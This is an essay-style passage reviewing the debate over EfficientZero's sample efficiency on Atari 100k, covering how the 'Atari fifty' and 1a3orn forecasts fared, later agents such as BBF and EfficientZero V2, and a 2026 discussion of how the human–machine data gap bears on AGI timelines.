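Christiano thought that an agent trained on 100,000 steps spends most of its effort learning to make sense of the screen, which a human player can already do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, raised a different problem with comparing EfficientZero to people. He imagined someone who plays a chess program for 15 minutes, just long enough to learn the rules, and then sits in a chair for 8,000 years playing against themselves in their head. That person would be very good at chess after 15 minutes of experience, but nobody would call them a fast learner. Byrnes argued that EfficientZero's two-hour figure similarly leaves out everything it does with its learned model.

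EfficientZero runs 50 simulations before each move, and each simulation adds one new state, so it predicts roughly 5 million imaginary steps over 100,000 real ones. It also runs many more searches when it refreshes its training targets. The imaginary steps form short branches from real positions rather than whole games, so their number cannot be converted directly into hours of practice.

gwern replied that the chess story was too dramatic. EfficientZero alternates between real and imagined play, which is more like spending a year on games in one's head, playing one short match against a champion and then going back for another year. The difference matters because a 15-minute sample might not include an unusual rule, such as capturing en passant, and no amount of thought afterwards would reveal it. But gwern's main answer was that the method did not matter. If people cannot learn efficiently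 by imagining games and machines can, "so much the worse for them. The goal is to win."

Kokotajlo agreed and proposed comparing total costs. Four GPUs cost perhaps $10,000 and last about two years, or roughly 20,000 hours, so they cost $0.50 an hour. A seven-hour training run would cost $3.50 before electricity, which is probably less than a person's wages for learning the same game. Kokotajlo conceded that because the method was different, there was "a shred of hope" that it would work less well on important or dangerous tasks. But it might also work better on those tasks, since people may do well at Atari partly because other people designed the games for them.

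Byrnes agreed that EfficientZero was useful, and pointed out that in robotics imagined practice is far cheaper than real practice. But Byrnes was treating sample efficiency as a clue to how the algorithm works and what else it could learn. AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. If follow-up work showed that it could have learned the rules from 100 games and imagined the rest, the 40 million would still be an important fact about it. Another commenter suggested that brains might also rehearse without our noticing, for example when a solution suddenly comes to mind. If so, the total amount of human practice, real and imagined, is also unknown.

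gwern and Kokotajlo were right about tasks in which real experience is the main expense and an agent can learn an accurate model. A forecast of AGI needs the further assumption that the same approach works in settings much harder to model than an Atari game. Byrnes doubted this because EfficientZero plans one time step at a time. A person who decides to go to the shop and buy cucumbers makes a plan that covers millions of muscle movements without considering each one.

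### Scaling the result up to longer tasks

Kokotajlo tried to supply the missing step with a calculation. It challenged the view that AI would master short tasks by about 2030 but long ones only by 2040 or 2050, because each example of a long task takes so long to experience.

- Two hours of Atari contain about 1,000 clips of seven seconds, so suppose that an agent needs 1,000 examples to learn a task.
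- If one example of an important real-world task lasts 20,000 hours, 1,000 of them last 20 million hours, which is $10^7$ times EfficientZero's playing time.
- A project in 2030 might spend $10 billion on hardware, where EfficientZero needed $10,000 ($10^6$ times as much), get 100 times the compute for each dollar and run for 100 days where EfficientZero took one. Together these give $10^{10}$ times as much compute.
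- Longer training would use $10^7$ of this, and the remaining factor of 1,000 could pay for a larger network.

Kokotajlo called the argument crude. Its first step is the weakest, because nothing in EfficientZero's results shows that 1,000 examples would be enough for a task as varied as running a company. The calculation also accounts for computing but not for the time needed to collect experience, and 20,000 hours is more than two years. When Kokotajlo later asked LessWrong readers what would happen if someone kept scaling EfficientZero up, one replied that its network was tiny and that a reasonable model of the real world might have to be $10^8$ times larger. That was only a first guess, but with that figure in Kokotajlo's calculation, the project would need 100,000 times more compute than it had.

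Byrnes objected that many important tasks lack the right training data. A developer who wants an agent to write original research posts can train it on plenty of finished posts, but not on the thinking that went on in the writers' heads. Training on a post with a new insight might teach the agent that insight without teaching it how to come up with new ones. Kokotajlo accepted that this example would probably fail and suggested a chatbot instead. A company could train it first on records of human conversations, then let it talk to hundreds of thousands of users for several years, with their satisfaction ratings as the reward. Kokotajlo thought such a system would work well enough to be catastrophic. The ratings solve the problem of finding a reward, but the example still depends on EfficientZero's planning carrying over from a game with at most 18 possible actions to open-ended conversation.

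### The "Atari fifty" forecast

A 2016 forecast offered a more concrete test of whether progress was ahead of schedule. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that asked AI researchers when various milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach them within a year if it chose to. One milestone, known as "Atari fifty", was beating human novices on half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play. The 33 respondents gave it a median of 6.6 years, or about the start of 2023. Matthew Barnett raised this milestone under gwern's link post but cited a figure of five years, or 2021. He added that asking the question differently had produced a 25% chance of at least 20 years.

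Barnett thought EfficientZero's result resembled the milestone. gwern replied that EfficientZero might already have reached it, and was probably close if it hadn't. EfficientZero's mean score after two hours was about 1.9 times the human reference. Its scores seemed to rise in a straight line, so after 20 minutes, a sixth of the time, the mean should have been about 0.3 times the reference, which is as low as a novice might plausibly score.

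This estimate does not settle the question. The survey did not define a novice's score. The milestone also concerns the number of games, while a few games such as Breakout dominate the mean, so an average of 0.3 is compatible with poor scores on most games. The usual full set has 57 games, half of which is more than 28, but Atari 100k has only 26, so succeeding on all of them would not have been enough. However, Ye and colleagues were not aiming at a 20-minute limit, and an agent designed for that limit could train for longer on the little data it had.

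The same survey's other Atari milestone was easier to judge, but it still took some interpretation. It required an agent to beat professional testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. In 2020, DeepMind announced that its agent Agent57 had passed the human reference on all 57 games. Katja Grace, who led the survey, wrote in *Atari early* (2020) that this was probably enough, after considering whether the reference scores represented professional testers and whether 57 games counted as all of them. The respondents' median forecast in 2016 was 8.8 years, or about 2025, so the milestone arrived early. How early depends on how the answers are combined. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used another method on the 2016 answers and got an even chance by late 2033.

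Zhang and colleagues counted only two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by 1 January 2022, two months after EfficientZero appeared. They counted Agent57's result and a program's victory over top poker players but not Atari fifty, although they thought that some of the remaining milestones might already be feasible. The 2022 and 2023 surveys in the same series as the 2016 one asked about Atari fifty again. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that the 2023 survey kept every task from 2016 whether or not the organisers would judge it achieved, so its inclusion does not mean that they considered the milestone unmet. The 2023 respondents gave Atari fifty at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

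## How the forecasts and the argument have aged, 2023 to 2026

### 1a3orn's forecasts and first grading

In *EfficientZero: How It Works*, 1a3orn claimed that much improvement remained and predicted when it would come. Sample efficiency would rise by at least 25% towards the start of a window from May 2022 to November 2023, six to twenty-four months after the essay, and by at least 100% towards the end. 1a3orn also expected researchers to try the full set of 57 Atari games, with some success, and larger video games, where the methods would work well. Within one to four years, diminishing returns on Atari would lead the field to move from single games to agents that handle many tasks.

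The first and last forecasts are in slight tension. The last is based on diminishing returns, and the first can be right only if at least one more doubling on Atari is possible before those set in.

In LessWrong's review of posts from 2021, 238 people voted and the essay came 39th of the 149 posts with at least one written review, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. Voters rated how good or important a post was, so the essay's rank is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts were.

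In early 2023, 1a3orn graded the two forecasts separately. The first was wrong so far, because EfficientZero still held the Atari 100k record and the predicted early 25% gain had not arrived. 1a3orn marked the second, a shift to multi-task work, as correct, but admitted that it had not been hard to predict and that proper evidence would need a full literature review. 1a3orn gave two examples of the shift. Gato was a single DeepMind agent for many tasks, and DreamerV3 was a model-based agent that did well on Atari 100k and several other benchmarks and could obtain a diamond in Minecraft.

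### Atari 100k after EfficientZero

The first serious challenger appeared in May 2023, inside 1a3orn's window, when *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) introduced BBF, a model-free agent descended from SPR. Its network has 15 layers, compared with three in older Atari agents, and each layer is four times the standard width. BBF makes eight learning updates for every environment step (a replay ratio of 8). A large network trained this hard on two hours of play would normally overfit, so every 40,000 updates BBF moves its early layers halfway towards random values, resets the later ones completely and relearns from stored play. When Schwarzer and colleagues simply enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor, SR-SPR, that agent's performance collapsed.

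BBF does no tree search, but it keeps SPR's self-prediction loss, and removing that loss lowered its scores substantially. So only the SPR half of "MuZero plus SPR" seems necessary for human-level sample efficiency on these games. BBF also used less compute. It took ten hours on half a GPU per game, while EfficientZero took about eight and a half hours on four GPUs and some 512 processor cores.

Whether BBF beat EfficientZero depends on which average is used. BBF had a higher mean, a lower median, and a slightly higher interquartile mean (1.045 against 1.020). The comparison included only three EfficientZero runs per game, so the difference in interquartile mean is too small to mean much.

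A clearer gain came in March 2024, four months after the window closed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, reported a mean of 2.428 and a median of 1.286, with 15 of the 26 games above the human reference. One of their main changes takes the off-policy correction further. EfficientZero used fewer real rewards from older games, but V2 drops them altogether for old data and trains on the average value found by a new search:

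$$\hat V(s_0)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{H_n-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r_t+\gamma^{H_n}\,\hat v_{H_n}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of simulations, $H_n$ is the depth that simulation $n$ reaches, and the hats mark predictions. An inaccurate model would make this target worse than the old one, so V2 keeps using real rewards for the first 40,000 training steps and for its newest data. It also uses a different search, which compares a small sample of actions and needs 16 simulations per move on Atari instead of 50. These changes fit 1a3orn's prediction that some gains would need only another step in the same direction.

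The printed averages for V2 don't quite match the per-game scores in the same table, which give a mean of about 2.68 and a median of about 1.23. V2 leads BBF and EfficientZero on either set of figures.

Progress since then has been slow. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (August 2026) describes a model-free agent that averages several networks and resets any layer in which a few weights have come to dominate. The agent scores slightly higher than BBF on the interquartile mean, but the paper doesn't compare it with V2, whose mean and median are both higher.

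In November 2026, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox combined five copies of BBF into one agent, MeanQ-BBF (*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*). The copies learn from separate stores of experience and average their value estimates to reduce noise. Feigenbaum and colleagues ran everything at a replay ratio of 2 to save compute. MeanQ-BBF reached an interquartile mean of 0.96, against 0.84 for ordinary BBF at the same setting, using about eight times the compute. A single BBF network widened to a similar total size scored only 0.72 and used 14 times as much compute as BBF. MeanQ-BBF might well pass 1.045 at the full replay ratio, but the team did not run it at that setting.

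| Agent | Date | Mean | Median | IQM | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | November 2021 | 1.945 | 1.116 | 1.020 | 14 |
| BBF | May 2023 | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 | March 2024 | 2.428 | 1.286 | not given | 15 |
| Regulated Q-learning | August 2026 | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 | 14 |
| MeanQ-BBF, replay ratio 2 | November 2026 | not given | not given | 0.96 | 10 |

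EfficientZero's row uses the recalculation by Schwarzer and colleagues, who took the higher of its two published Qbert scores. On these figures, V2 appears to still hold the record more than two and a half years later.

### Turning scores into sample efficiency

V2's mean score is 25% higher than EfficientZero's, which resembles 1a3orn's first threshold, but 1a3orn forecast a gain in sample efficiency. Converting a higher score into a gain in sample efficiency depends on the shape of the learning curve, as it did in gwern's estimate for MuZero. If V2's score rises in proportion to the data, V2 matched EfficientZero's final mean after about 80,000 steps, a gain of 25%. If its score rises with the square root of the data, it needed only about 64,000 steps, a gain of 56%. For V2 to have doubled sample efficiency, scores would have to rise roughly with the cube root of the data. That is conceivable,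 but Wang and colleagues' final scores aren't enough to tell.

Learning curves, where available, show directly how much play an agent needs to reach a given score. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF needed about a fifth as much play as SR-SPR to reach a human-level interquartile mean. Even at a replay ratio of 2, BBF passed DreamerV3's 100,000-step result within 50,000 steps. BBF showed no such gain over EfficientZero, since both agents finish just above 1 and so must need similar amounts of play to get there.

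1a3orn's first forecast had not publicly come true by either the start or the end of its window, though the essay allowed for gains "in private if not in public". EfficientZero V2 probably delivered the 25%, but late. The missed forecast is also some evidence against the inference that many easy improvements remained, although researchers had less reason to look for them once agents had reached the human reference.

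### Where people still win

The averages don't show that in several games, a person with two hours of practice is far ahead of the agents. For each of these games, the table gives the best two-hour score among the agents listed in Schwarzer et al., Wang et al. and Feigenbaum et al.

| Game | Human reference | Best agent score | Agent | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 882 | DreamerV3 | 0.01 |
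| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | EfficientZero V2 | 0.05 |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 292 | MeanQ-BBF | 0.17 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 | EfficientZero V2 | 0.19 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 | EfficientZero V2 | 0.29 |
| Hero | 30,826 | 11,161 | DreamerV3 | 0.34 |

V2's gains were also uneven. It scored 61,810 on Asterix, more than twice EfficientZero's score, but zero on Freeway, where EfficientZero scored 21.8.

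### More games and larger tasks

1a3orn's forecast about the full Atari set was nearly right. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 55 games, with the emulator set to repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. The 29 games outside Atari 100k were much harder for BBF, but it still roughly matched DQN on them with a five-hundredth of the data, so the researchers had not merely tuned it to the 26 games in Atari 100k.

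Agents have also succeeded at larger video games, though mostly with a different family of methods. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) presented EMERALD, which, like the Dreamer agents, learns a model of the game and practises inside it without MuZero's tree search. It was the first agent to beat human experts on Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, within ten million steps. Ten million steps is still 100 times the Atari 100k allowance.

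The multi-task forecast is harder to judge. DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2 cover many benchmarks, but they train a new agent for each task. V2 outscored DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks, many of them simulated robot control with continuous movements that the original EfficientZero could not handle well. Training one agent to learn many games at once is harder. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that a single model reached 110.4% of the human reference on Atari 100k, compared with 114.2% for STORM, an earlier agent, in the same researchers' tests. The shared model took up about half the storage, but its score is not evidence that learning one game made the others quicker to learn. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) still treats a highly sample-efficient generalist as a goal.

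Ankesh Anand had suggested another route in the comments on 1a3orn's essay, where he or she expected more agents to start from general-purpose pretrained models and need only a little fine-tuning on the task. That prediction describes the later development of language models better than that of Atari research.

### Tree search and language models

Other readers of the essay discussed adding EfficientZero's kind of planning to language models such as GPT-3, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model would generate possible continuations, a second network would rate them, and tree search would choose among them. One commenter put the cost at about $80 per token, assuming a million simulated steps for each real one at GPT-3's price of 8 cents per 1,000 tokens. With the 50 simulations that EfficientZero runs before each move, the cost would be 0.4 cents per token.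 Another commenter thought that sampling 20 or 100 answers from a language model and keeping the best was already planning, in a sense, and might capture most of the gains because deeper search has rapidly diminishing returns. That view has aged well. Reasoning models, which became standard in 2025, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These models use more computation on each answer, as the advocates of search had wanted, but the usual training method is model-free and involves no tree search.

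### The 2026 debate about the gap

On 1 June 2026, a LessWrong post citing 1a3orn's essay returned to the question of why deep learning needs so much data, with examples from well beyond Atari. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens.

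The author thinks most of this gap disappears once you account for three differences between people and language models. People already have priors, or assumptions about how the world works, from evolution and years of experience. Hardware and data constraints have pushed developers towards networks much smaller than the brain, trained on far more text than a person reads. The brain also appears to learn partly by planning with a model of the world, which developers have not yet applied to language models in the same way. The author accepts that better algorithms are available, but expects most of them to need more computation than today's systems use.

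The best evidence for the role of priors is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues. They altered a simple platform game to remove the visual cues that people rely on. In different versions, they replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, added distracting blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made things with the same function look different, and rotated the game so that gravity no longer pointed down. Most of these changes slowed players substantially even when made alone. When the researchers masked the main object cues together, the time to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty, and players explored almost at random. A reinforcement learning agent, tested on a smaller related game, was largely unaffected by the loss of the object cues, though it learned more slowly when similar things stopped looking alike.

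A more than tenfold slowdown is large, and it may understate how much priors matter, because the players still knew that objects persist and that actions have causes. But some of the slowdown may have come from the altered screens being confusing to look at. The experiment supports the old reply to Lake and colleagues that it is unfair to compare an adult with a randomly initialised network. It cannot show how people and networks would compare if both had the same background.

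Steven Byrnes answered that he had always meant this fair comparison. He argued that if a general-purpose learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, somebody would already have built self-driving cars that way, since it would be far easier than what the companies do now. He also doubted that rich sensory data explains much. By his estimate, vision supplies over 99% of the brain's sensory input, yet people born blind are just as capable where sight is not directly relevant. On EfficientZero, he repeated his 2021 point that imagined practice still counts when comparing learning algorithms.

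1a3orn conceded that some ideas are missing, especially for building world models that carry over to new tasks, but gave about a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2, with some ordinary additions and around two years of varied driving data, could drive as well as a person. That model would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer, which may be one reason nobody has built it. 1a3orn and Byrnes therefore disagree mainly about how unfamiliar the missing ideas are and how much computation they will take. Byrnes guesses that a single consumer gaming GPU could be enough to run human-level AI, and even to train it.

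The same gap can support very different forecasts. Byrnes thinks someone could find a much better algorithm that needs little hardware at any time. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that AGI is not near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. One commenter on the June post expected larger language models and more reinforcement learning to produce AGI even without a breakthrough in sample efficiency. But the commenter thought such a system would be slow to learn deep new skills and so would not lead quickly to superintelligence.

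The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind shows that sample efficiency and timelines are only loosely connected. In June 2026 he argued that AI's progress had come from data and that sample efficiency had barely improved. This is plainly untrue of Atari, but it is a reasonable description of language models if their gains came mostly from more and better training material. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But in November, in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

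Patel did not need to see sample efficiency improve to shorten the forecast. Mathematics resembles Atari before 2021 in that practice is easy to generate. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times, and a proof checker can mark every attempt. Slow learning is therefore weak evidence for long timelines in fields where computers can generate and check practice attempts. It is better evidence about work where each attempt takes months or the result is hard to judge, such as running a company. But timelines for that work could still be shorter than slow learning would suggest, because AI systems that match the best AI researchers might find more efficient learning algorithms themselves.
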